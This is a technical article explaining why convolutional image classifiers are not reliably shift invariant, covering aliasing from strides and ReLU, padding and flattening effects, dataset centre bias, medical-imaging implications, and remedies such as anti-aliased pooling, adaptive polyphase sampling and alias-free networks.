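If a network consisted only of convolutions and strides, smoothing the image once at the start would be enough to prevent aliasing, because convolution can weaken or strengthen the waves in a signal but cannot create new ones. ReLU adds shorter waves when it cuts off the lower half of a smooth wave, because the cut leaves sharp corners that contain them.

With the filter (1, 2, 1), the two strided maps, (0, 8, 0) and (0, 4, 4), have the same sum. If the next layer adds a constant of −5 and applies a ReLU, the maps become (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0), and their pooled sums are 3 and 0.

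This can happen even with stronger smoothing. Azulay and Weiss repeat the exercise with an ideal filter, which removes every wave too short for the stride and leaves the others unchanged. Before the shift, the sampled map is a single 1 surrounded by zeros. After the shift, its largest values are two neighbouring entries of about 0.64. Both maps again add up to exactly 1. A threshold anywhere between 0.64 and 1 keeps the first response and removes the second completely.

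A ReLU can cause aliasing even when it is applied after downsampling. It acts on each value separately, so applying it after the stride gives the same result as applying it before. The high frequencies it creates therefore alias as if they had been present when the layer took its samples.

New short waves are only part of the explanation. In their *Supplementary material*, Chaman and Dokmanić prove that with squaring, which also creates short waves, a shift does not change the pooled sum after ideal smoothing. They put more emphasis on ReLU's threshold. Two slightly different maps cross zero at slightly different places, and ReLU turns this into a difference in the total. For a smooth wave 16 pixels long, sampled at every second pixel, their formula gives a sum of 2.41 over one cycle before a one-pixel shift and 2.61 after it, a difference of 8%. For a wave 64 pixels long, the difference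 is only about 0.5%. Whether the effect matters therefore depends on the network's learned weights and constants as well as its architecture.

### Measurements inside trained networks

If strides and ReLUs cause the instability, it should build up from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss tested this in three pretrained networks, including the 134-layer InceptionResNetV2. They kept each network fixed and trained a new final classifier, called a readout layer, to recognise ImageNet classes from an intermediate layer's feature maps alone. They then shifted the crop of each photograph by one pixel and counted how often the readout's top class changed.

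With readouts from early layers, the predicted class changed less than 5% of the time, and it changed more often as the readouts moved deeper into the network. In VGG16, the oldest of the three designs, the deepest feature maps were blurred, and their total response stayed roughly constant as the object moved. In the two newer networks, the deepest responses were sharper and could be strong at one position of the object and absent at another.

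This fits the theory, but depth brings more strides and more ReLUs at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. Readouts from different depths also differ in accuracy, which can affect how often their answers change. Azulay and Weiss made a more direct comparison by training two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with downsampling and one without. Both classified about 80% of the images correctly, but only the one without downsampling was fully invariant, even for shrunken photographs on a black background, which were not in its training data.

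Gruver and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images to calculate how much of the error in a network's output comes from each layer, accounting for how later layers magnify or weaken it. In the convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from non-linearities such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the largest single share came from the first step, which cuts the image into patches and is itself a convolution with a large stride. For ResNet-50, the breakdown was almost the same for rotation and changes of scale as for shifts, which points to aliasing as a shared cause.

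Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss part of this problem, because a ReLU on the full-resolution grid is exactly equivariant to such shifts. A half-pixel shift reveals the high-frequency components that the ReLU created.

The pattern also appears in the accuracy of a trained classifier. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks with global average pooling on handwritten digits, varying the size of the pooling window and matching the stride to it. As they shifted the digits across the image, accuracy rose and fell, with peaks at multiples of the window size for windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels.

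Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found traces of the same periodic pattern in a version of the much larger VGG16 to which they had added global average pooling at several depths. When they plotted its accuracy on digits against horizontal and vertical shift, regular vertical bands of lower accuracy appeared at image sizes of 128 × 128 and 256 × 256 pixels. The dips were small, at most about 4 percentage points for the smaller size, whereas the unmodified network could lose nearly all its accuracy when the digit moved far enough. They suggest that horizontal shifts disrupt the pooling windows more than vertical ones. Square windows alone do not explain this difference, and the many upright strokes in handwritten digits may contribute to it.

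## How image borders, dense layers and training data make position matter

A network that never downsamples avoids aliasing, but its output can still depend on where an object lies in the image. Filters can detect position from the image borders, and dense layers can give every position its own weights. How much this matters depends heavily on where objects appeared in the training images.

### How padding marks the edge

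A 3 × 3 filter centred on a border pixel needs values from outside the image. Most networks fill in zeros (zero padding), which also keeps the feature map the same size as its input.

The filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. On an endless, uniformly grey strip, its output would be zero everywhere. On the strip (2, 2, 2, 2, 2), with a zero added beyond each end, the output is (2, 0, 0, 0, −2), which a ReLU changes to (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The feature map is now nonzero at its left end, even though the strip contains no edges.

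Borders can also erase a response. The filter (1, 0, 0) copies each pixel's left neighbour, so it moves the whole row one place to the right. Suppose a network applies this filter three times to a five-pixel strip and then takes the maximum. The result is 1 if a single bright pixel starts in the first or second place, but 0 if it starts in any of the last three, because it moves off the end. The network has shared weights, a stride of one and global pooling, yet its output still depends on whether the pixel starts near the left or right end. Each further layer extends the effect by one pixel.

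Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks learn such filters in training. They placed the same image patch at the top left or the bottom right of a larger image and trained a network to tell the two apart. A single layer with one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling did so perfectly. They then added wider and wider black margins around the images to test how far the effect reaches. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the positions with a 128-pixel margin on every side. No pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so the borders can influence responses anywhere in it. BagNet-33, a ResNet variant whose deepest filters cover only 33 × 33 pixels, could not distinguish the positions far from the border.

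They then tested whether a network uses position when the task does not require it. Each image showed a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to identify which was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top, and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom. One test set kept these positions and the other swapped them.

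| Border handling | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, map keeps its size | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding (full convolution) | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the network with ordinary zero padding had mostly learned "top" and "bottom" instead of the order of the colours. All four versions had the same strides, which leaves border handling as the explanation. The network without padding did even worse on the swapped images, so the effect does not depend on the zeros. Without padding, some of a filter's weights never pass over the outermost pixels. Full convolution adds enough zeros for every weight to pass over every pixel.

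Position was an unusually strong cue in this test because it predicted the class perfectly during training. The effect on ordinary photographs is smaller. When Kayhan and van Gemert trained four ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes, full convolution raised consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

### Position information in ordinary networks

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to classify ImageNet photographs encode position. They froze the networks' weights and trained a readout, a single 3 × 3 convolution without padding, on the feature maps. The readout had to produce an image that brightens steadily from left to right, whatever the photograph shows, which is possible only if the feature maps contain information about position.

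The rank correlation between the readout's picture and the correct one was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the readout worked directly on the photographs. ResNet-152 reached 0.99 with an all-black image, so the position information does not depend on the content of the input image. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the fifth, as one would expect if the border's influence spreads inwards from layer to layer.

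Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Islam and colleagues did not retrain the network's filters afterwards, so some of the drop may have occurred because the change disrupted its features generally. The experiment also cannot show whether the classifier uses the position information. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) offers some evidence that it does. At least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep convolutional networks specialise in detecting padding, and this information changes the network's prior probability for most classes.

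In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) traced a traffic-light detector's failure to padding. The detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when the light was in a certain horizontal band of the image, but a high score when they moved the scene up or down. Padding with mirrored image values instead of zeros removed this blind spot.

They also found that the usual image size makes the problem lopsided. When a 3 × 3 filter crosses 224 pixels in steps of two, it covers the padding on the left but stops short of the padding on the right. ResNets repeat this at all five downsampling steps. Retraining ResNet-50 on 225 × 225 pixel images that held no extra information raised its accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

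### Why flattening ties weights to positions

VGG16 and some other networks flatten their last feature maps into one long list of values. A dense layer then gives every entry its own weight. VGG16 ends with 512 maps of 7 × 7 positions, so its list has 25,088 entries.

For a single map with values h_i and weights w_i, the contribution to the score is Σ w_i h_i. If the content moves one place to the right, the contribution becomes Σ w_i h_{i−1}. With the weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the map (0, 0, 8, 0, 0) contributes 8 before the shift and 0 after it. As long as no content moves past the end, the two sums agree for every map only if all the weights are equal. Global average pooling makes the weights equal, because multiplying the mean of n values by one weight w is the same as giving each value the weight w/n.

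Training on objects in many positions can make a dense layer's separate weights for the same feature similar across positions. But each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value it multiplies, so if a feature never appears at some position during training, its weight there stays close to its random starting value. A network that flattens its feature maps therefore depends especially strongly on where objects appeared in the training images.

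In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) measured how much of a shift in the input remains at different depths of small networks with three convolutional layers. The shift was still visible in the last feature maps, and the dense layers removed more of it than the convolutional layers did. The networks became much less sensitive to shifts when their last feature maps were only one pixel in size, which leaves no positions to tell apart.

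In a larger test, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared VGG16 with versions that use global average pooling, on 160 ImageNet classes. They filled the space left by each shift with repeated image content to avoid black borders. Pooling reduced the average relative loss under shifts of up to 50 pixels from 0.09 to 0.05.

Global average pooling discards the location of a value within a map, but it cannot undo changes that padding or strides have already made to the values. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 that ended in global average pooling to name the grid cell containing a small photograph. Its accuracy was 100% on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells. Different feature maps responded to different parts of the image, so the list of averages encoded the photograph's position.

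### Photographers centre their subjects

Most photographers put their subject in the middle of the picture. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the photographs were centred close-ups of the face. Using statistical tests, they also found biases in the subject's position and size across the other categories.

This helps to explain why their networks were stable on typical photographs but not on unusual ones, even though training had included randomly placed crops. Training only rewards a network for classifying crops of the training images correctly, so the network can become invariant for pictures like those, such as centred close-ups of terriers, and not for others. Three networks of different designs had similar flip rates on equally unusual images. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the shared training data, but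 all three networks also downsample, which could also explain the similarity.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut each object out of its ImageNet photograph, filled the hole with plausible background, and pasted the object back at the centre or in the top right corner. When objects were 56 pixels wide, a ResNet-50 classified 38.6% correctly at the centre and 32.5% in the corner. At 112 pixels, the figures were 65.9% and 64.2%, so size mattered far more than position. A ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) did better overall, but for small objects the gap between centre and corner grew from 6 to almost 11 percentage points.

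A centre bias alone does not show whether the data or the borders cause it. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, attribute the loss of accuracy near the edge to both. For object detectors, *Zone Evaluation* (2023) attributes uneven performance mainly to differences between the objects in different zones of the image, and hardly at all to absolute position. Full convolution made the detectors perform more evenly across zones but not more accurately.

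The bias also exists outside convolutional networks. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that match images to captions, most of them transformers. One version of OpenAI's CLIP identified both objects in a picture 62.9% of the time when the main object was near the centre and 31.9% when it was not.

### Learning invariance from examples

Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network that learns an object in one place recognises it elsewhere. They put pictures 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a black 224 × 224 canvas and trained networks to classify at least 95% of them correctly. They then tested the networks on the same pictures all over the canvas, so any errors had to come from the change of position.

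VGG16 trained only on handwritten letters shown in one place recognised about 5% of letters across the canvas, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing. When it was trained on ImageNet first and then on letters in one place, it recognised 84%. This pretraining improved every network in the study. Without it, only DenseNet-121 did well on most of the image datasets, and Biscione and Bowers could not explain why.

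VGG16 also learned translation invariance without large photographs, from letters placed all over the canvas. After then learning digits at a single position, it recognised 96.8% of them across the canvas.

Each class had to move around the canvas during training for the network to recognise it regardless of position. In one experiment, Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each. Letters appeared everywhere, but the network recognised each letter only in its own area, and it did not learn to recognise digits in new positions either. In a second experiment, seven letters appeared only in the top right quarter and the rest only in the other three quarters. Again the network failed to recognise letters outside the region where they had appeared in training.

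Later training can damage invariance that a network has learned. Some networks learned to classify pictures of three-dimensional objects anywhere on the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After further training on the same kinds of objects at one position, their average accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%. Biscione and Bowers suggest that the networks had learned to ignore areas where nothing appeared during the second round of training.

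### Architecture or training data

Kauderer-Abrams concluded that augmentation matters most and architecture is secondary, which seems to conflict with the explanation based on sampling. Kauderer-Abrams trained five small networks to read handwritten digits, once on 50,000 centred digits and once on 12,500 digits in four random positions each, so both training sets had 50,000 images. Kauderer-Abrams then moved test digits by up to ten pixels in each direction and plotted the change in the class scores as a translation-sensitivity map. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more stable than a network with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred ones.

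However, all five networks had a dense layer after the convolutional part. The experiment varied the number of convolutional and pooling layers but did not include global average pooling, which removes position-specific weights. Two of the five networks did not downsample, so aliasing cannot explain their sensitivity. The results show that training data matters a great deal for networks that flatten their feature maps, but not that architecture in general is secondary.

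Azulay and Weiss's small network without downsampling was invariant even on unfamiliar images, which suggests that architecture matters more than training data. Their proof assumes that the feature map moves with the image, which is not true near a padded border. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on objects in a single position. VGG16 with global average pooling reached 98% across the canvas without pretraining. ResNet-50 also has global average pooling but did poorly, and the checkerboard pattern of its errors suggests that its strides were the cause.

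The two positions are compatible. Architecture can make a network invariant to translation, even for images unlike any in its training set, but only if the design handles strides, borders and flattening together. Most standard designs do not handle all three, so the stability of these networks depends largely on the training data.

### Centred lesions and standard views

Many medical datasets are more uniform than ImageNet. A mole is usually in the middle of its photograph, and the heart is in roughly the same place in every standard chest X-ray. The likely effects described here are inferred from experiments on ordinary images, not measured on medical ones. A classifier trained on centred lesions should handle small offsets like those in its training crops but be less reliable for a lesion near the edge. Pretraining on varied images should help, although later training on centred lesions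 could undo part of the benefit.

Position can be useful on standard views, and Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use it where it really distinguishes the classes. The danger is that position can match the class only by coincidence, as in their test with coloured blocks. If radiographers X-ray the sickest patients in bed, and these patients tend to lie lower in the frame, a network could learn to treat a low position as a sign of disease.

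Studies of medical images give only partial evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports that zero padding changes a network's features for skin pixels near the image border. In *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?* (2020), Murase and Suganuma gave networks explicit position information for outlining organs, which appear in similar places in different patients. This information helped in some cases, but they concluded that absolute position may matter less for this task than people think. *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images* reports that convolutional networks were more consistent than transformers under random shifts. It also notes that the value of invariance depends on the disease, because some lesions always occur at the same site.

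In the most direct test, reported in *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, researchers randomly moved the box around each bone tumour on X-rays by up to 30%. They repeated this 50 times, calculating the AUROC on an external test set each time. A ResNet50 pretrained on medical images had the highest average AUROC and the least variation, which suggests that the choice of pretraining data affects how well a model tolerates a badly placed box. The test does not show how often an individual patient's result changed.

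## Ways to make networks steadier under shifts

Removing every stride eliminates aliasing, but every layer then has to work at full resolution. Chaman and Dokmanić consider this impractical for large networks because of the memory and computation it requires. Most fixes therefore keep the downsampling and change either the layers around it or only the input images.

### Blurring before downsampling

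Zhang puts a small blur in front of each stride. Take the eye detector again, with a map that contains a single 1 at position 4 or position 5. The filter (1, 2, 1)/4 replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours:

eye at position 4: (0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0, 0),

eye at position 5: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0).

A stride of 2 then keeps (0, 0, 1/2, 0) in the first case and (0, 0, 1/4, 1/4) in the second. Both sum to 1/2, whereas without the blur the sums were 1 and 0. This works for any map away from the borders, because the filter cancels a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel (−1 + 2 − 1 = 0). The alternating sum A is therefore zero after the blur, so a one-pixel shift no longer changes the pooled sum.

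A ReLU in the next layer can still restore the difference. If the layer subtracts 0.3 from every value before the ReLU, the first map becomes (0, 0, 0.2, 0) and the second becomes all zeros, so their sums are 0.2 and 0.

In a max-pooling layer, Zhang takes the maximum at every position, applies the blur, and then keeps every second value. Under ordinary max pooling, a one-pixel circular shift of the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) doubled the average output. With the blur, the output is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) before the shift and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) after it, so the average stays at 0.75. For a convolution with a stride of 2, Zhang uses a stride of 1 instead, then applies the ReLU and the blur before keeping every second value.

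Zhang reports that ResNet50's consistency under crop shifts on ImageNet rose by 0.8 percentage points with a two-pixel blur filter, by 1.7 with the three-pixel filter (1, 2, 1)/4 and by 2.1 with a five-pixel filter. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose, by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which was unexpected because blurring discards information.

The blur adds no weights to train, but a convolution that used to have a stride of 2 now computes four times as many values, so Zhang left the first strided convolution of ResNet50 unchanged. Too much blurring also removes detail that the classifier needs. ImageNet classifiers seem to tolerate moderate blurring well, but this may not hold for mammograms, where the finding can be a cluster of calcium specks only a few pixels wide. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) refines the method by having the network predict a separate blur filter for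 each location, so it can blur less where there are edges to preserve.

### Choosing the sampling grid from the content

An ordinary stride of 2 always keeps the even positions, although the odd ones would make an equally valid smaller map. In adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced, the choice depends on the values in the map:

1. Split the feature map into its four interleaved grids, one for each combination of even or odd rows with even or odd columns.
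2. Compute the norm of each grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values across all the layer's feature maps.
3. Keep the grid with the largest norm and discard the other three.

The one-dimensional example has only two grids, and the layer keeps the one that is not all zeros. This is the even grid when the eye is at position 4 and the odd grid when it is at position 5. The kept grid is (0, 0, 1, 0) in both cases, so the output is the same.

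A circular shift swaps the grids' labels and may move their contents by whole cells, but it does not change their values. The norm depends on neither the labels nor the order of the values, so the layer selects the same grid. Its output is therefore unchanged except for a possible shift by whole cells, and a ReLU adds no other difference. The same reasoning applies to the next layer, and global average pooling removes any remaining shift. This holds exactly only if the network uses circular padding.

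Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet without shifted images and tested it with circular shifts of up to 32 pixels. Consistency was 80.4% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with the widest blur and 100% with APS. Accuracy rose from 64.9% for the ordinary network to 67.1% with APS. On CIFAR-10, the networks with APS were perfectly consistent even before training, when their answers were not yet useful. APS can fail if two grids have exactly the same norm. In the versions that combined APS with a blur, this happened for 2 to 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images.

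Keeping the grid with the smallest norm would be just as consistent as keeping the one with the largest. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) introduces a layer that learns the selection rule during training. A small shift-invariant network scores every grid with the same weights, and the layer keeps the grid with the highest score. A circular shift reorders the scores along with the grids, so the guarantee still holds. APS is the special case in which the score is the norm. In figures that Shifman and Weiss collected from earlier papers, ResNet-18 reached 69.1% accuracy on ImageNet with the learned rule and 67.6% with APS.

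Saha and Gokhale (2025), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, studied how strongly different downsampling layers favour the largest values. They call this tendency maximum-sampling bias and found that networks with more of it were less shift invariant, although the correlation alone does not show that the bias causes the instability. Their learnable pooling layer, TIPS, reduces the bias, and they describe the extra computation it requires as marginal.

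A more recent method moves the grid's origin instead of choosing among fixed grids. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) centre the grid on the largest value in the feature map. They describe the map as a weighted sum of smooth, wavy curves around that centre, then use the weights (the moments) to build a smaller map. If the feature map shifts circularly, the centre shifts with it, so the weights and the smaller map stay exactly the same.

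With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this method and APS both reached 100% consistency, but this method was more accurate (95.5% against 94.5%). With the smaller ResNet-20, their accuracy was the same. Singh and colleagues also timed the pooling step alone, which took 0.27 milliseconds for max pooling, 0.41 with a blur, 2.56 with APS and 2.71 with their method. They tested only small images and expect the computation to be a problem for large feature maps. The method could also be weak on noisy images because it depends on a single largest value, and noise that makes a different position the largest would move the centre.

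### Removing aliasing from every layer

APS does not guarantee consistent outputs under fractional shifts, which resizing often produces. After a half-pixel shift, none of the four grids contains the original values. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) reports tests of APS on ConvNeXt with circular shifts. APS raised consistency from 94.8% to nearly 100% for whole-pixel shifts, but only from 92.0% to 93.2% for half-pixel shifts.

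Their own network avoids aliasing in every layer. An ideal filter before each stride is not enough, because the waves that ReLU adds can be arbitrarily short, and no grid is fine enough to hold them all. A polynomial creates only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for example, gives

cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2,

a constant plus a wave half as long as the original. Michaeli and colleagues therefore use the polynomial a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that the network learns, as the activation function (the non-linear step between convolutions). The layer first interpolates the feature map onto a grid twice as fine, which has room for the new waves. It then applies the polynomial, removes every wave that the original grid cannot hold, and returns to that grid.

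Normalization layers, which rescale feature maps to keep training stable, can also make a network less steady under shifts. ConvNeXt's normalization layers rescale each position by its own factor, which can create short waves just as an activation function does. Michaeli and colleagues instead use a single factor for the whole layer.

The finished network was 100% consistent for both whole-pixel and half-pixel circular shifts. Before the last change, the interpolation around the activation function, consistency was only 97.0%. Accuracy on unshifted images fell from 82.1% to 81.0%, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalization. At the worst of many half-pixel shifts, the network's accuracy stayed at 81.0%, while the ordinary ConvNeXt's fell to 73.7% and the APS version's to 79.7%.

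Training and classification both take much longer. Training took 418 hours instead of 84 on the same eight graphics processors, and classifying one image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. A hospital that reads a few hundred scans a day would hardly notice the slower classification, but the longer training could discourage a developer who has to train many versions of a model.

Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, applied the same approach to U-Nets, networks that shrink an image step by step and then enlarge it again to produce another image. Hospitals use U-Nets to outline organs and clean up scans, tasks for which the goal is equivariance. Scanvic and colleagues trained theirs to sharpen blurred photographs. They measured how closely shifting the input matched shifting the output, in decibels, where 20 more decibels mean an error ten times smaller. For circular shifts,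 agreement rose from 38 decibels in the ordinary U-Net to 82, and the sharpened images were slightly better, but the network ran about seven times more slowly.

They also put the ordinary layers back one at a time. Ordinary max pooling, unfiltered upsampling or an unfiltered activation function each lowered the agreement to about 46 decibels, so a single aliasing layer undid most of the gain. Standard layer normalization lowered it to 54 decibels, whereas batch normalization, which uses one factor per feature map, left it at 81. Zhang's combination of max pooling and blur reached only 47, hardly better than max pooling alone. Measuring agreement in decibels is a much stricter test than counting changed classes, and this result does not contradict the gains on ImageNet.

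Polynomial activations reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments of Michaeli and colleagues, but with them the U-Net's sharpened images were almost no better than the blurred ones. Scanvic and colleagues therefore used a smooth relative of ReLU with filtering. This makes their guarantee approximate, but in practice the agreement was higher than with polynomials, which magnified small rounding errors.

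U-Nets can also use APS with a matching upsampling layer, which Chaman and Dokmanić introduced in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021). This layer puts values back on the grid they came from, which makes the whole network equivariant to whole-pixel circular shifts. In tests on MRI and CT reconstruction, equivariance improved with no loss of image quality, even for images unlike those in the training set.

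### How circular guarantees hold up under crop shifts

Scanners and cameras produce crop shifts, in which new content enters at the edge of the image. The proofs for APS and alias-free networks do not cover these shifts. The new content can change which grid has the largest norm, and so which grid APS selects.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested their CIFAR-10 networks with circular shifts and with shifts made by cropping. The networks had circular padding in the first test and zero padding in the second. To make the cropped shifts, the researchers added a three-pixel black margin to each image and cut out a window at a random position. The table gives the consistency of two of the networks.

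| Downsampling | ResNet-18, circular shifts | ResNet-18, crop shifts | ResNet-50, circular shifts | ResNet-50, crop shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Five-pixel blur | 98.2% | 95.1% | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| APS | 100% | 95.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| APS with five-pixel blur | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 96.0% |

Under crop shifts, APS alone was hardly better than a simple blur, and with the smaller ResNet-20 it was slightly worse (92.5% against 93.5%). APS was clearly better only under circular shifts. All the repairs still helped under crop shifts, and combining APS with blur worked best for ResNet-18.

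The alias-free ConvNeXt was more stable than the ordinary network of the same size when Shifman and Weiss tested both with crop shifts on ImageNet photographs. The worst one-pixel shift changed the class for 2.7% of the images, compared with 10.2% for the ordinary network. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 12.3% and 24.8%. The alias-free network's representation was less stable than its predicted class. For 10.2% of the images, a one-pixel crop shift changed which picture the network retrieved as most similar. A buyer who reads "100% shift consistency" in a product description should ask which kind of shift the developer used.

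The gap between circular and crop shifts is widest for the U-Net. Judging by the decibel figures, the modified version's error under circular shifts was about 150 times smaller than the ordinary version's. Under crop shifts, agreement rose only from 43 to 47 decibels, which makes the error about a third smaller.

For some medical images, a crop shift is close to a circular shift. Michaeli and colleagues give the example of a retinal photograph, which shows a bright disc on a uniform black background. As long as the disc stays inside the frame, black pixels leave at one edge and enter at the other, so the two shifts give the same image. A head scan surrounded by air should behave similarly, apart from noise in the background. This does not hold for a close-up of skin or a chest X-ray that cuts through the shoulders.

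### Selecting the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss designed a method for handling crop shifts that works with any trained classifier without retraining. It scores every possible crop of a fixed size and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. If two shifted versions of a photograph both contain that crop, the classifier receives exactly the same pixels. The score does not have to identify the object. One version of the score multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, adds up the products and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to blobs that stand out from their surroundings.

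The guarantee comes from counting. If the image is n pixels wide and the crop k pixels, the crop fits in n − k + 1 places along each axis. With n = 224 and k = 140, that is 85 places. An adversary who can move the image by one pixel either way can reach 87 places in total, and 83 of them are available in every version of the image. The method always chooses the same crop if the best of all the crops lies in one of the shared places. When the score is equally likely to favour any place, the probability of this is

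(83/87)² = 91.0%.

For shifts of up to Δ pixels, the general bound is

worst-shift robustness ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

At nine pixels it has dropped to 42%. The measured results were better than the bound, because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. With DINOv2 and the Mexican hat filter, the share of images that changed class fell from 6.6% to 1.2% at the worst one-pixel shift, and from 15.8% to 10.6% at the worst shift of up to nine pixels. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The small ConvNeXt lost more accuracy, dropping from 78.3% to 72.9%.

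A smaller crop strengthens the guarantee but discards more of the picture. A crop of 140 × 140 pixels keeps only 39% of a 224 × 224 image. That may be enough to recognise a golf ball, but a nodule at the edge of a lung could lie outside the chosen crop, and the method would then miss it consistently across shifts. Starting from a larger image helps. Choosing a 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image should not reduce accuracy compared with the standard procedure, according to Shifman and Weiss, but the bound for one-pixel shifts is then only 78%.

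The counting argument also assumes that the two images are identical wherever they overlap, but noise always differs between two photographs of a mole. This noise could change which crop is selected, particularly with the remainder rule, where a tiny change in the sum can turn a high score into a low one. It could also change which grid APS selects when two grids have similar norms. Neither guarantee therefore covers a second photograph of the same mole.

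### Training on shifted images and averaging over them

The least demanding remedy is to train the network on randomly shifted copies of its images, which adds no computation when the network is used. On CIFAR-10, Chaman and Dokmanić found that this raised the consistency of ResNet-18 under circular shifts from 90.9% to 97.8%, almost as much as the widest blur (98.2%). The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar images. When they turned the test images upside down, consistency fell to 84.9% with shifted training images and to 89.2% with the blur, while APS stayed at 100%. However, the APS network classified only about 45% of the upside-down images correctly.

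Shifts also do more harm on unfamiliar images if a network has only learned to tolerate shifts. Michaeli and colleagues added noise, blur and other damage to ImageNet photographs, then searched for the worst fractional shift. As the damage became more severe, the share of accuracy lost to the shift grew from about 5% to as much as 23% in the ordinary and APS networks, while the alias-free network lost none. This result supports building stability into the architecture when a hospital has an older scanner or poorer lighting than the developer's, although the shifts in this test were circular.

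A user who cannot retrain the model can run it on several shifted copies of the image and average the scores. For circular shifts, the average over all positions is exactly invariant, because shifting the image only changes the order of the copies. A ResNet-18 with circular padding gives the same answer for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, so 1,024 copies (32 × 32) are enough for exact invariance, but that is too many for routine use.

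Averaging over fewer copies gives a weaker guarantee that also covers crop shifts. Suppose the software averages the scores of m × m neighbouring crops. If the image moves one pixel sideways, m new crops replace m of the m² old ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the average can change by at most m/m² = 1/m. With 25 crops (m = 5), the limit is 0.2, too loose to be of much use. But if the scores of the old and new crops differ by no more than 0.05, like the mole's two scores, the average changes by no more than 0.01. That makes a flip less likely, though a patient whose average is within 0.01 of the operating threshold can still get a different answer. Dermatology models often use this kind of averaging, with rotations and reflections as well as shifts.

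### Shift invariance and adversarial perturbations

More invariance may make a network easier to mislead in other ways. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) starts with two images of d pixels each, one with a single white dot (+1) on a grey background (0) and the other with a single black dot (−1). The distance between them is 2, so a linear classifier can put its boundary halfway, and an adversarial perturbation must have a size of at least 1 to cross it.

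Now suppose the classifier has to be invariant to circular shifts. It must give the same answer wherever the dot is, and Singla and colleagues prove that the best it can do is to use the same weight for every pixel. It then measures only average brightness. Subtracting 1/d from every pixel of the white-dot image brings the average to zero, and the size of this change is

√(d · (1/d)²) = 1/√d.

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 1/224, a change too small to see. Singla and colleagues also prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling learns this boundary. A real network behaved almost exactly as they predicted.

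One experiment used handwritten digits and networks with one convolutional layer. Varying the amount of circular padding raised consistency under shifts from 18% to 98% while the filters stayed the same size. The more invariant networks were less robust to adversarial perturbations. On ImageNet, AlexNet was the least consistent of the convolutional networks and the most robust, and vision transformers were less consistent but more robust than ResNets. The ImageNet comparisons are weaker evidence because the networks differ in many other ways.

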